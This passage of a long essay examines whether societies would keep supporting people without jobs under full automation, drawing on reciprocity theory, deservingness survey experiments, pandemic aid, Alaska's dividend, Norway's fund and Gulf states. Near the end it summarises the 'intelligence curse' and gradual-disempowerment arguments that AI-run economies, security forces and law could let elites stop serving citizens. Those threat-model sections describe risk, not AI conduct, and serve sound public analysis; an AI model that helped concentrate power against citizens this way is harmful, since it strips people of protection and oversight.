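A society therefore can't use people's inability to contribute to settle what it owes them, because it first has to justify the arrangements that made them unable. This objection is especially strong against the owners of fully automated firms. If having nothing to offer cancelled a person's claims, the owners could escape their obligations by making everyone else useless. Buchanan did not think that the excluded should always get their way, since the adults in his card-game example also have a legitimate interest in playing bridge. He would presumably allow a society to automate if the gains were large, but it would then owe something to the people it had excluded.

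### Surfers and the duty to contribute

Nussbaum, Kittay and Buchanan mostly had in mind people who cannot contribute. Philosophers disagree more about people who can contribute but don't want to. Rawls wrote in 1988 that people who surf all day off Malibu should find a way to support themselves. He proposed counting leisure as a benefit, so that anyone who refused to work would already have extra leisure equal to a standard working day, say eight hours. Under full automation the standard working day would be zero hours, so the surfer would have no more leisure than anyone else, and Rawls's reason for refusing him money would no longer apply.

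Stuart White, a British political theorist, argues in *The Civic Minimum* (2003) that people who willingly share in what others produce should make a reasonable contribution in return, because otherwise they treat the others as a means to their own comfort. The duty applies only to people who are able to contribute, and in proportion to their ability. Caring for children or relatives counts as a contribution. The duty binds people fully only if the economy is reasonably fair, so a government that tolerates great inherited wealth has a weaker case for demanding contributions from the unemployed.

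Philippe Van Parijs, a Belgian philosopher, argues that even people who choose to surf instead of work should receive public support. His argument begins with two people who have equal rights to a piece of land. "Crazy" wants to work all of it, and "Lazy" would rather not work much. If Crazy pays Lazy to use Lazy's half, Lazy is living on the value of his own share and is not exploiting Crazy.

Van Parijs extends this from land to jobs. Suppose a woman earns £30,000 in a job she would have done for £22,000. Van Parijs argues that she gets the extra £8,000 because good jobs are scarce, and that people who never had a chance at the job have as much right to that money as she does. In *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?*, Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019) treat most income in rich countries as a gift, much of it from earlier generations who developed the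 technology. They would tax these gifts and pay everyone the highest basic income the economy can sustain. People who worked would still earn more on top.

Gijs van Donselaar, a Dutch philosopher, objects that Lazy, who does not want the land for himself, profits only because Crazy wants it, and that Crazy would be better off if Lazy had never existed. White objects that good jobs pay well only because many people go to work, and that people who refuse to work have a weaker claim on the proceeds.

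Van Parijs and Vanderborght concede that reciprocity has a deep appeal, but they argue that it should govern particular joint efforts, such as cooking a family meal or keeping a city clean, and not people's basic entitlements. They also argue that supporters of reciprocity have a practical reason to accept a modest basic income, because officials cannot reliably tell people who are unable to work from people who are unwilling. The reviews of lost Medicaid coverage and the English workhouse support this claim. But Van Parijs and Vanderborght admit that most people would need to see justice very differently before they accepted payments without obligations. As a first step, they would consider a "participation income", which requires some useful activity but not a paid job.

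Van Parijs and Vanderborght insist that their case does not depend on robots taking everyone's job, but full automation would change it. Scarce jobs would no longer be worth much, so almost all of the gift would consist of inherited technology and natural resources. The machines' owners could answer that they had paid for them. That gives them a reasonable claim to part of the return, but not to the part owed to the centuries of science that made the machines possible.

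A duty to contribute normally applies only to people who can, so under full automation a healthy person without a job would not violate White's principle, just as a disabled person who cannot work does not violate it today. This removes an objection to supporting people without jobs, but it does not show that anyone has to support them. To show that, White would need his other beliefs, especially that nobody should be poor through bad luck. Some duty to contribute might also remain, because people could still keep a neighbour company or serve on a jury.

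The remaining disagreement would be about how much to pay. Van Parijs argues for the highest basic income the economy can sustain. At present that limit depends partly on how much less taxpayers would work if taxes rose. Without human labour, it would depend on how heavily the state could tax the owners of machines before they stopped building them.

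## Experiments on who the public thinks deserves help

Van Parijs and Vanderborght conceded that most people are not ready for payments without obligations. Since the 1980s, researchers have measured public attitudes with survey experiments, in which groups read different descriptions of a claimant or a programme and then answer the same question. People are assigned to the groups at random, so a clear difference between the groups' answers must come from the descriptions.

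These experiments can partly test the public-opinion version of the argument about full automation. If voters support people without jobs mainly because they expect those people to work later, they should be most generous to claimants with good job prospects and least generous to those with none.

### Five criteria

Researchers use the word *deservingness* for people's judgement of whether a recipient ought to be helped. The Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot shaped the field with his analysis of a 1995 survey, which asked people in the Netherlands how far 29 different groups had a right to financial support. Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare State Deservingness in the Era of Mass Higher Education*, summarise the five criteria that researchers now use. People tend to think a claimant more deserving in these circumstances:

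- **Control:** she had little responsibility for her situation.
- **Attitude:** she seems grateful and compliant.
- **Reciprocity:** she has contributed to society, or people expect her to contribute later.
- **Identity:** she seems to belong to the same group as the person judging her.
- **Need:** her financial or health needs are great.

Future work comes into only one of the five criteria, reciprocity, and past work can satisfy that one too.

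Van Oorschot (2006) found that Europeans ranked elderly people as most deserving of help, followed by sick and disabled people, the unemployed, and immigrants. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that support depends on expected work, because elderly people are the least likely of the four groups to take a job. But they do well on most of the other criteria, since nobody chooses to grow old and most elderly people have paid taxes for decades. The ranking therefore shows that people can support a group without expecting it to work, but elderly people have a work record, which people who grew up under full automation would not have.

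Reeskens and van der Meer (2019) asked 23,000 Dutch people how much unemployment benefit various fictional claimants should get. The claimants' efforts to return to work made the most difference, followed by whether they were to blame for losing their jobs, and then whether they were of foreign origin. Immigrants remained at a disadvantage even when everything else about them was favourable.

Laenen, Rossetti and van Oorschot, in *Why deservingness theory needs qualitative research*, studied focus groups in three kinds of welfare state. The participants talked about control, reciprocity and need, but not about attitude or identity. People may be reluctant to tell strangers that they would favour natives, so the Dutch experiment is probably the better guide to how much identity matters.

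### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The best-known American experiment varies only the name given to the spending. Since 1984 the General Social Survey, a national survey, has asked some respondents whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". In the first three years, just over 20% thought it spent too little on welfare, while nearly two-thirds thought so about assistance to the poor. Gregory Huber and Celia Paris later found that people associate the two phrases with different programmes, which may account for some of the gap.

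The political scientist Martin Gilens offered another explanation in *Why Americans Hate Welfare* (1999). He found that white Americans' opposition to welfare depended most on whether they thought Black people were lazy. The news media encouraged people to associate Black Americans with poverty. Between 1988 and 1992, 62% of the poor people pictured in the leading news magazines were Black, compared with 29% of poor Americans.

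Gilens also analysed an experiment in a 1991 survey that described a woman in her early thirties who had a ten-year-old child and had been on welfare for a year. Some respondents heard that she was Black and others that she was white. White respondents judged the two women about equally on average. But those with a low opinion of the Black mother opposed welfare much more strongly than those with an equally low opinion of the white mother.

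Gilens's evidence matters for full automation because it concerns what people assume about claimants they have never met. If there were no jobs, nobody could refuse one, but a voter who has long thought of a group as lazy might still think so.

### Lazy or unlucky

In *Deservingness versus values in public opinion on welfare*, Petersen, Slothuus and colleagues tested how people react to details about a claimant. In 2006 they telephoned 2,043 Danes and told each of them about one of four people on social welfare: a woman in her fifties, a woman in her fifties who had been injured at work, a young man, or an old man who had worked all his life. They then asked whether the government should make the person do more job training and similar activities in return for the money.

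People's political values normally predict their views on welfare fairly well. But those values stopped making a difference when the description of a claimant gave a clear reason to think the person deserving, such as an injury or a lifetime of work. This happened both among people who knew little about politics and among those who knew a lot.

Aarøe and Petersen (2014), in *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare*, tested the idea in two countries with very different welfare states. About 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Danes each read about one of three men on social welfare and said whether the rules for people like him should be stricter.

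| What respondents read | Result |
|---|---|
| A man on social welfare | Americans wanted stricter rules than Danes did |
| A man who had always worked, lost his job through a work injury and was keen to find another | Americans and Danes agreed, and were sympathetic |
| A man who was lazy and could not be bothered to look for a job | Americans and Danes agreed, and were unsympathetic |

When told nothing else about a man on welfare, Americans were more inclined to assume that he was lazy and Danes that he was unlucky. Two sentences about him removed the difference between the countries. Aarøe and Petersen think this is because our ancestors benefited from sharing with people who would return the favour and refusing cheats, so people evolved to look for signs that a claimant is motivated to give something back.

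If that is right, people care more about a claimant's willingness to contribute than about what he will contribute. That would be good news for people without jobs under full automation, since many of them would be willing to work. But the experiment cannot show which detail persuaded respondents. The unlucky man had an injury, a full work record and a wish to work, while a young adult under full automation would have no work record and no way to show that he wanted to work.

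### When good prospects count against a claimant

Diessner and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of expected future work. In October 2024 they showed 3,916 Americans pairs of people who had recently lost their jobs and asked which should get more income support from the government. The claimants differed in age, sex, education and family background, but all had worked full time on the same income, so differences in past contribution could not explain the choices.

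Having a university degree lowered a person's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points. The penalty was larger among respondents who believed that graduates find new jobs more easily. Half of the respondents first read that computers and similar technology had helped graduates and hurt other workers, and they favoured non-graduates more strongly than the other half did.

People thus gave less to the claimants they thought most likely to work again. The Dutch results suggest that people punish claimants who do not look for work, and these American results suggest that they also give less to claimants who will soon find it. The most sympathetic case would then be someone who wants a job and cannot get one, which would describe much of the population under full automation.

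Respondents had to choose one person from each pair, so the experiment shows who they would help first, not how much they would give. They were also asked only about income support, and people might well favour the claimant with better prospects if they were allocating places on a training course.

### Does it help to call spending an investment?

Step 2 of the argument about full automation is that the investment framing helps to keep welfare spending in place. Researchers could test this by describing one programme as an investment, as help for people in need, or as something the recipients have earned, and comparing support for each description. They have run parts of this test.

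*What Do I Get?* reports an experiment in Argentina on a housing programme for poor people. Middle- and upper-class citizens with right-wing views were more willing to support the programme, and to accept higher taxes for it, when the description emphasised that it would raise productivity. The description made less difference to people on the left. This is good evidence that presenting welfare as an investment can win over some reluctant better-off voters. Under full automation, housing the poor would no longer raise productivity, so this argument would stop persuading these voters.

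American conservatives were harder to persuade to support basic income, a regular cash payment with no conditions. Yeung (2022), in *Can Conservatives Be Persuaded?*, tested two descriptions that should have appealed to them. One presented basic income as a way to equalise opportunity and encourage self-responsibility, and the other as a way to shrink the bureaucracy. Neither raised conservatives' support or changed the reasons they gave for opposing the policy. Most of them associated it with the Democratic Party, although the descriptions mentioned no party and many had never heard of basic income.

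Appeals to need can also win support for a programme. In 2019, Niederdeppe, Winett and colleagues randomly assigned 4,363 Americans to read one of four messages in favour of state spending on childcare, or no message (*Evidence-Based Message Strategies to Increase Public Support for State Investment*, 2021). They conclude that simple messages about the need for affordable, good childcare for everyone can raise support. So the word "investment" in a title does not always mean that the persuasive argument is about future earnings.

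Support for investment is also weaker than it first appears. In the eight European countries covered by Busemeyer's *Public Opinion and the Politics of Social Investment* (2017), large majorities usually say they want more spending on education. Support fell significantly when people learned that the money would come from other parts of the welfare state, such as pensions or unemployment benefits.

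The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment that Gassmann and Timár (2025) registered for Germany and Hungary in *Public spending on families in aging populations*. They planned to show one group a two-minute video about how family benefits help parents and children now, another group a video about how such spending supports the economy and future pensions, and a third group no video. With 7,000 people, they expected to be able to detect an effect of about 4 percentage points. The public registry lists no results.

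The evidence for step 2 is therefore modest. Nobody has shown that voters in general support welfare because they see it as an investment, though this framing seems to matter to some better-off people on the right. The appeal to past contributions has been tested less as an argument for a whole programme, and the Danish experiment includes past contributions only as a fact about one old man.

### Workers who lose their jobs to machines

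If people judge claimants largely by how much control they had over their situation, they should be sympathetic to workers replaced by machines, who did not cause their own job loss. *Automation versus openness* tested this on 3,100 people of working age in Spain in late 2018. Respondents saw two unemployed people at a time and chose which should have priority for a guaranteed monthly income with no time limit. The descriptions differed in several ways, including why each person had lost their job.

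Someone who lost a job to robots or software was about 20 percentage points more likely to be chosen than someone who lost it through low productivity. Being middle-aged instead of young made roughly the same difference. But people replaced by machines were no more likely to be chosen than people whose employer had moved production abroad or failed through bad management, and respondents were most sympathetic to those who had lost their jobs through illness.

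The same respondents read about a company that dismissed nearly all its workers. About 57% wanted the government to compensate the workers, and 79% wanted it to offer them training. The figures were almost the same whether robots or other people took over the jobs. Respondents therefore seem to see losing a job to automation as ordinary bad luck, which makes a worker deserving of help but no more so than a worker replaced by another person.

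Americans may even regard automation as fair. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, gave Americans a story about automation and found that it did not make them want more government intervention. They did not think automation especially unfair to workers and felt that firms were justified in automating. However, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025), in *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, found that 3,500 Americans expected politicians to do more to prevent layoffs from automation or offshoring than layoffs from ordinary bankruptcies. The findings may differ because Baccini and colleagues asked about preventing layoffs, and people can think a firm is justified in automating and still want the government to protect jobs.

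**Warnings about AI.** Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political statement about AI and automation that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

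When respondents chose a preferred policy, however, all three statements raised support for redistribution by a similar small amount. Since one of the statements was optimistic, this suggests that thinking about the subject at all mattered more than fear of losing work. Almost 43% said they would sign a petition on the issue, but only about 3% did.

Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anelli and others showed workers videos of AI performing a main task of their own occupation. The videos raised support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. The OECD's 2024 survey of more than 27,000 people in 27 countries fits this pattern. About 35% thought an AI tool likely to take over their job or job opportunities within five years. These respondents were more likely than others to support a tax on robots (roughly 60% to 47%) and slightly more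 likely to support a basic income (about 55% to 50%), but they were less keen on retraining. The survey compares people who already held different views, so it cannot show that fear of AI changed anyone's mind.

In that survey, respondents who agreed that many people receive welfare without deserving it were less likely to support a basic income or higher unemployment benefits as a response to AI. They were more likely to support robot taxes and training, which are meant to keep people in work.

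In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age British adults use generative AI. Those who used it liked the technology better and did not feel more at risk. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy, so something other than fear for their own jobs must have caused the shift.

Training is the most popular remedy for AI job losses in most polls. Northeastern University describes a study by Beatrice Magistro and others in which 6,000 Americans and Canadians read about job losses from AI or offshoring and rated possible responses. Supporters of all parties rated retraining far above the alternatives. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports a 2026 poll in which 84% of working-class American voters favoured free training or education for displaced workers. Fortune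 (2026) concludes from another poll that workers want "help navigating the transition, not a check to sit it out".

These polls show how strongly people prefer work to benefits when work is available. They are less informative about full automation, since retraining helps only if there is another job to train for. Spanish respondents also liked training best, but 57% of them still wanted compensation for the dismissed workers.

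### Payments during the COVID-19 shutdowns

In the spring of 2020 governments ordered much of the economy to close, and tens of millions of people lost their jobs through no fault of their own. In March, Congress passed a law that gave most American adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Researchers at the University of Chicago estimated that this supplement left more than two-thirds of eligible workers with more than their old wages. This was a sharp departure from the principle of less eligibility, but when the Pew Research Center asked in April, 88% of Americans said the aid law had been the right thing to do, with almost no difference between the parties.

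The agreement weakened once employers began to hire again. In the summer of 2021 about half the states, nearly all with Republican governors, ended the extra unemployment benefits before the federal programme expired. Their governors argued that the money was keeping people from taking jobs. The control criterion predicts this, because voters and politicians could again suspect claimants of refusing work.

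A British study by Robert de Vries, Ben Baumberg Geiger and their colleagues examined whether this sympathy extended to other claimants. It found that people thought those who claimed benefits during the pandemic were much more deserving than those who had claimed before it. General attitudes to benefits for the unemployed hardly changed, however, because people treated the pandemic claimants as a separate case.

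British policy drew a similar line between people who could not work but still had an employer and people who could not work and had no job to return to. The furlough scheme paid employees 80% of their wages, up to £2,500 a month, to stay at home. A single adult over 25 with no job to return to got about £410 a month in Universal Credit, including a temporary increase of £20 a week, plus any help with rent.

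Support for basic income also rose while the shutdowns lasted. In the spring of 2020, Daniel Nettle and colleagues asked people in Britain and the United States about a basic income for the pandemic and its aftermath, and about one for normal times. Support was much stronger for the pandemic version. Respondents gave more weight than usual to a system that was simple to run and reduced stress and anxiety.

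The shutdowns are the closest any rich country has come to having a large part of its population unable to work, and the public readily supported paying those people. But almost everyone expected the closures to end, so the payments could be seen as temporary support until people returned to work. Most recipients had also been earning a few weeks earlier. Under full automation, recipients could not expect to return to work, and in time few would ever have earned anything.

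### The criteria in a world without jobs

The table applies the five criteria to a healthy adult who reaches working age after full automation and owns nothing.

| Criterion | How she would fare | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Well | She could not get a job however hard she tried |
| Need | Well | She would have no other income |
| Reciprocity | Badly | She has paid in nothing, and nobody expects her to |
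| Attitude | Unclear | She could be grateful, but could not show it by looking for work |
| Identity | Unclear | It depends on who is judging and how they see her |

Control and need count strongly in her favour, and they are the reasons the public supported payments during the pandemic. Reciprocity counts seriously against her, although the experiments provide little evidence of how much it would matter on its own. Almost every sympathetic claimant in them had worked before. The Dutch respondents cared most about effort to return to work, but they were comparing claimants who could all look for a job.

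People might come to accept contributions other than paid work. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India and asked what they would do if they lost their job but kept an income. Among the third of the sample who valued their work mainly for its own sake, 57% said they would volunteer or care for others. Among the roughly one quarter who worked mainly for the money, 79% said they would choose leisure or travel. Voters who counted care as a contribution would therefore approve of many of these people but resent many others.

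If nearly everyone lived on the same payment, most voters would be judging people like themselves, which should increase support for recipients. But the argument could also shift to who belongs to the country. The Dutch experiment gives reason to expect this, since a good work record did not close the gap between immigrants and natives. Without work records to compare, foreign origin might count for more.

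Blue Rose Research, whose poll on AI unemployment Bruenig cites, asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that the most popular form of ownership was for every citizen to own an equal share of the machines. Most respondents also wanted the public to share in the profits of AI companies, and even among Trump voters this was more popular than private ownership. The respondents did not object in principle to people receiving money that machines had earned.

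Respondents did object to receiving it without working. When asked how the government should support people, they preferred a guaranteed job to a basic income, and fewer than 30% of any group welcomed the freedom to pursue their own interests. Under full automation, a guaranteed job would mean paying a person to do what a machine could do more cheaply. Parishes in the 1830s had trouble making work of this kind useful, though it was easy to invent. Respondents may have accepted this for the sake of dignity, or they may not have pictured a world where the work had no purpose.

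It is hard to know how much weight to give these answers. All the participants live in an economy that needs workers, and most have had a job, want one or depend on someone who works. They judge claimants against a standard that most adults around them meet. Solow expected the norm of self-reliance to weaken as fewer people followed it, and surveys cannot measure that change before it happens. Surveys also measure what voters want, whereas Drago and Duvenaud worry about whether governments would still have a reason to listen.

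The change would probably come slowly. In the first decades of full automation, most voters and recipients would remember having worked, and could see the payments as help for people who had lost something or as a return on what they had paid in. Their grandchildren, with no such memories, might find it odd that anyone had ever connected income with a job, or might no longer see why the owners of the machines should pay them at all.

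## Alaska, Norway and the Gulf states

A *rentier state* gets its revenue mainly from a resource such as oil, and little of it from taxes on its people's work. Drago treats these states as the closest existing example of a government that does not need its people, and expects automation to push other governments in the same direction.

If he is right, oil money should lead governments to neglect schools and welfare. The government of Equatorial Guinea does neglect them. But Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend, Norway spends the return on its oil savings on public services, and the Gulf monarchies have given most of their working citizens government jobs.

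### Alaska's dividend

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska $900 million for drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay, and the state spent the money within a few years. Many residents felt they had little to show for it. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The legislature may spend only the fund's earnings.

Governor Jay Hammond regarded Alaskans as the owners of the oil and wanted to pay them part of the fund's earnings. He also expected that people who received a yearly cheque would stop politicians from raiding the fund.

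The first dividend law, passed in 1980, would have paid $50 for each year a person had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. A resident of 21 years would have received $1,050 and a newcomer $50. Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. The state defended the difference partly as a reward for what long-term residents had contributed. In 1982 the Supreme Court struck the law down by eight votes to one, holding that a state may not distribute benefits according to its citizens' past contributions. The legislature then paid everyone $1,000.

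Residents of any age now qualify after a full calendar year in the state, whatever their income and whether or not they work, though a serious criminal conviction can disqualify a person from that year's payment. Fortune (2025) calls the dividend "a sort of bonus that Alaskans get for living in the state", and describes a mother whose cheque, together with her two sons' cheques, would cover a $2,600 bill.

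State law still contains a formula for the dividend:

dividend = ½ × 21% × (the fund's income over the last five years) ÷ number of recipients

If the fund earned $4 billion a year, its five-year income would be $20 billion. The formula sets aside 21% of that, or $4.2 billion, and pays out half. With 600,000 recipients, each would get $3,500.

Alaska has not followed its dividend formula since 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the dividend money after oil prices fell. The state supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend needs the legislature's approval like any other spending. According to Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024), lawmakers have set the amount in budget negotiations since 2017.

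| Year | Payment per person | State election that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 | Yes |
| 2023 | $1,312 | No |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Yes |
| 2025 | $1,000 | No |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Yes |

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Juneau Empire's *This year's official Permanent Fund dividend*, and the 2025 figure from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025). The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) states that the 2026 payment includes $200 for energy costs. Residents may own the oil in principle, but like American pensioners, they receive the amount the legislature approves that year.

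The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested whether the dividend made people work less. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had matched Alaska's before 1982, and followed both until 2014. The share of Alaskans with a job stayed about the same as in the comparison group, while the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or roughly a sixth. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less, but that residents spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which hired more staff.

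This is good evidence that a small unconditional payment does not make large numbers of people quit work. It is much weaker evidence about a payment large enough to live on, because few people could give up a job for $1,000 or $2,000 a year.

### The dividend against the school budget

Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax, so the dividend and public services depend heavily on the same money. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that the $83 billion fund pays for 50–60% of state operations. A $1,000 dividend was expected to cost $685.3 million, more than any state department except education ($1.4 billion) and health ($1.1 billion).

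According to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), the 2025 payment was the smallest in the state's history after inflation. Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed about $3,900. Paying that to the same number of recipients would have cost about $2.7 billion, more than the education and health departments combined.

Dunleavy had won office in 2018 by promising full dividends. In 2019 he vetoed about $440 million of state spending, including roughly 40% of the state's support for the University of Alaska. After protests and a campaign to remove him from office, he accepted a much smaller cut to the university, spread over three years.

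Hammond was right that people would defend the cheque. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government. Voters' support for the cheque does not necessarily extend to schools, however. Alaskan politics gives some support to Duvenaud's worry that people who live on transfers would have to fight over shares. But Alaskans have fought over how much to pay everyone rather than which group should get more, probably because everyone receives the same amount.

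When lawmakers cut Alaska's flat dividend by $1,000 to pay for services, a poor child loses as much as a millionaire. An income tax would take more from the millionaire, but many Alaskans want neither the tax nor the cut.

### Norway's fund

Norway found oil in 1969, but it pays no individual dividend. Since 1996 the government has put its petroleum income into what it now calls the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad and, despite its name, has no pension obligations. Under a rule adopted in 2001, the government may spend roughly the fund's expected annual return after inflation. Ministers first estimated this at 4% of the fund's value and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The money goes into the general budget alongside taxes.

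The table compares the two funds, using Alaska's value in 2025 and Norway's at the end of 2024. The amounts per resident are approximate.

| | Alaska | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the fund | $83 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| Value per resident | $112,000 | $310,000 |
| Share the government may spend each year | 5% | 3% |
| Amount that allows per resident | $5,600 | $9,300 |
| Amount paid to each resident in cash | $1,000 | Nothing |

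(Alaska applies its 5% to an average of earlier values, so the real figure is a little lower.)

In *Learning by Failing*, the economic historian Einar Lie uses government archives to trace the design and rules of Norway's fund to earlier policy mistakes rather than a master plan.

Oil did not create the Norwegian welfare state. Norway introduced its national insurance scheme, which covers old age, disability and unemployment, in 1967, two years before it discovered oil. Denmark, Sweden and Finland built similar welfare states without much oil. According to VoxEU, an economics site, income per person in 2005 was $42,000 in Norway and between $32,000 and $35,000 in the other Nordic countries. Oil probably explains much of that difference, but it does not explain why all these countries have free hospitals.

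Norway is an awkward case for Drago because its fund would earn just as much if no Norwegian finished school, yet the government pays for university tuition. In the earlier version of the essay, Drago thought Norway's model might be an answer to the problem. But the fund covers only about a fifth to a quarter of the budget, and most of the rest comes from taxes that depend on people's work. Norway can therefore show that a democracy with a large unearned income keeps its welfare state, but not what a democracy does when it no longer needs workers.

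### Public jobs in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies come closer to that, since most of them have never taxed their citizens' wages. They share the oil money through free schooling and health care, cheap housing loans and subsidised fuel and electricity, but mainly through jobs. Under Kuwait's 1962 constitution, work is a duty of every citizen and the state must try to make it available.

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Chan, Bales and colleagues conclude from the research that such jobs can keep people content, but that they also make people dependent on the state and unwilling to accept ordinary wages.

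These jobs resemble the guaranteed work that Americans preferred to a basic income in the Blue Rose survey. Gulf governments could have sent every citizen a cheque, as Kuwait did once, in 2011, for 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) each. They usually paid salaries instead, even though many of the jobs were unnecessary. A salary lets a citizen feel that he has earned the money, and it gives the ruler some hold over him because he could lose the job.

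Foreigners do most of the other work. Under the sponsorship system, *kafala*, a migrant's right to live in the country depends on an employer. In 2021 Qatar, which has relaxed its rules more than most Gulf states, introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month, plus food and housing or an allowance for them. Migrants rarely qualify for citizens' benefits, and those who lose their jobs usually have to find another quickly or leave. A migrant's claim on the country depends on current work much more strictly than an American's benefits do under any work requirement, while a citizen's claim depends mostly on birth.

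### Qatar as a model of full automation

In the essay that cited pensioners as a reason for optimism, Barnett and colleagues also offer Qatar as a glimpse of life after work. They compare AI systems and robots to Qatar's migrants, and humanity to its citizens. Their figures are roughly right, but two of them need explaining.

| Claim in the essay | Check |
|---|---|
| Migrants make up about 94% of the workforce | In line with the usual estimates |
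| Citizens make up the remaining 6% | True of workers; citizens are about a tenth of residents |
| The minimum pension is over $5,700 a month | A 2022 law sets it at 15,000 riyals, about $4,100; a housing allowance of 6,000 riyals would bring it to about $5,770 |
| Citizens retire at 50 | This is the earliest age, after 25 years of contributions; the normal age is 60 |

Qatari pensions therefore depend on a work record, even if the work was often a comfortable government job. The essay also overstates how much migrants contribute to Qatar's wealth. They built the towers and run the hotels, but much of the money comes from one of the world's largest gas fields, which is state-owned and needs few workers.

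The comparison also assumes that people would be in the position of Gulf citizens rather than migrant workers. Qataris receive benefits because the state that owns the gas counts them as citizens. If a small group owned the machines and controlled the government, everyone else's position might be closer to that of a migrant whose job has ended. Barnett and colleagues think this is unlikely in rich democracies. They argue that campaign spending has only small effects on voters, and that if the rich could stop redistribution, they would have done so long ago. That argument is reasonable for the past century, when the rich needed other people's work, but it may not hold under full automation.

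Qataris have little formal control over their government. Voters elected two-thirds of an advisory council in 2021, and in 2024 a referendum abolished those elections. Qatar's benefits show that a ruler may look after people who can't vote him out, but not that those people could make him continue. Benefits that don't require a work record can also depend on who counts as a citizen. Since Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in May 2024, the government has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had gained it through marriage.

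### Why a state might stop caring

Drago argues that taxes give governments a reason to pay for schools, fair courts and benefits that make it safer to start a business. In 2022 taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. Drago and his co-author Rudolf Laine expect this share to rise steeply as AI companies replace workers. They suggest watching for the point at which rich countries' revenues look like those of Norway or Saudi Arabia. By their figures, oil supplies about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

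They call the result the *intelligence curse*, after the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than their peers. They expect it to be worse than the resource curse for two reasons. Oil runs out, so oil states have some reason to educate people for other industries, but AI keeps improving. And an oil state still needs people to run the wells, staff the ministries and serve in the army.

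*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al. 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, develops the second point. It argues that states serve their people partly because they depend on them, and describes three forms of dependence that AI could weaken.

- **Tax.** A government that lives on the profits of AI has less reason to develop its people's abilities.
- **Security.** Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government cannot safely harm the families they come from. Automated forces would not refuse, and better surveillance could stop a protest before it began.
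- **Law.** Human judges and officials apply rules with some discretion. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret could become too complex for citizens to use or challenge.

They think elections do not fully answer this, because voting might continue while politicians relied on AI systems for advice, drafting and enforcement. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) similarly argues that once production and military power no longer depend on a country's population, elites would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic.

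*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), an economics paper that builds on work by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, formalises part of the idea. In its model, the elite redistributes just enough to prevent a revolt. The paper illustrates the range with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for maximum inequality.

| 2019 | Before taxes and transfers | After | Reduction |
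|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.505 | 0.395 | 0.110 |
| United Kingdom | 0.508 | 0.366 | 0.142 |
| Finland | 0.512 | 0.273 | 0.239 |

The three markets produced almost the same inequality, but the governments reduced it by very different amounts. Fear of revolt explains this poorly, since Finns are hardly twice as likely to revolt as Americans. Parties, unions and voters' beliefs probably matter more. The model is still useful because it implies that if redistribution depended only on the threat of revolt, automated police would reduce it even in a country that had become far richer.

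Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which Drago and Laine discuss, allow a rough test. The comparison comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had about $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, and the president's circle kept most of the oil money. (This makes it hard to accept the claim in *Position* that most Omanis live in abject poverty.)

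Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat each ruler faced. In the 1960s and 1970s Oman's sultans were fighting a Marxist rebellion in the province of Dhofar, and schools and clinics were a way to win people over. Across many countries, Eibl and Hertog found that movements seeking to take over the central government led to more welfare in oil-rich states, while other kinds of unrest did not. This supports Drago's view that fear of losing power can protect people even when their work brings in nothing. The finding is less reassuring about the future, because the sultans feared rebels whom an automated army might have defeated more cheaply.

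### Competition between states

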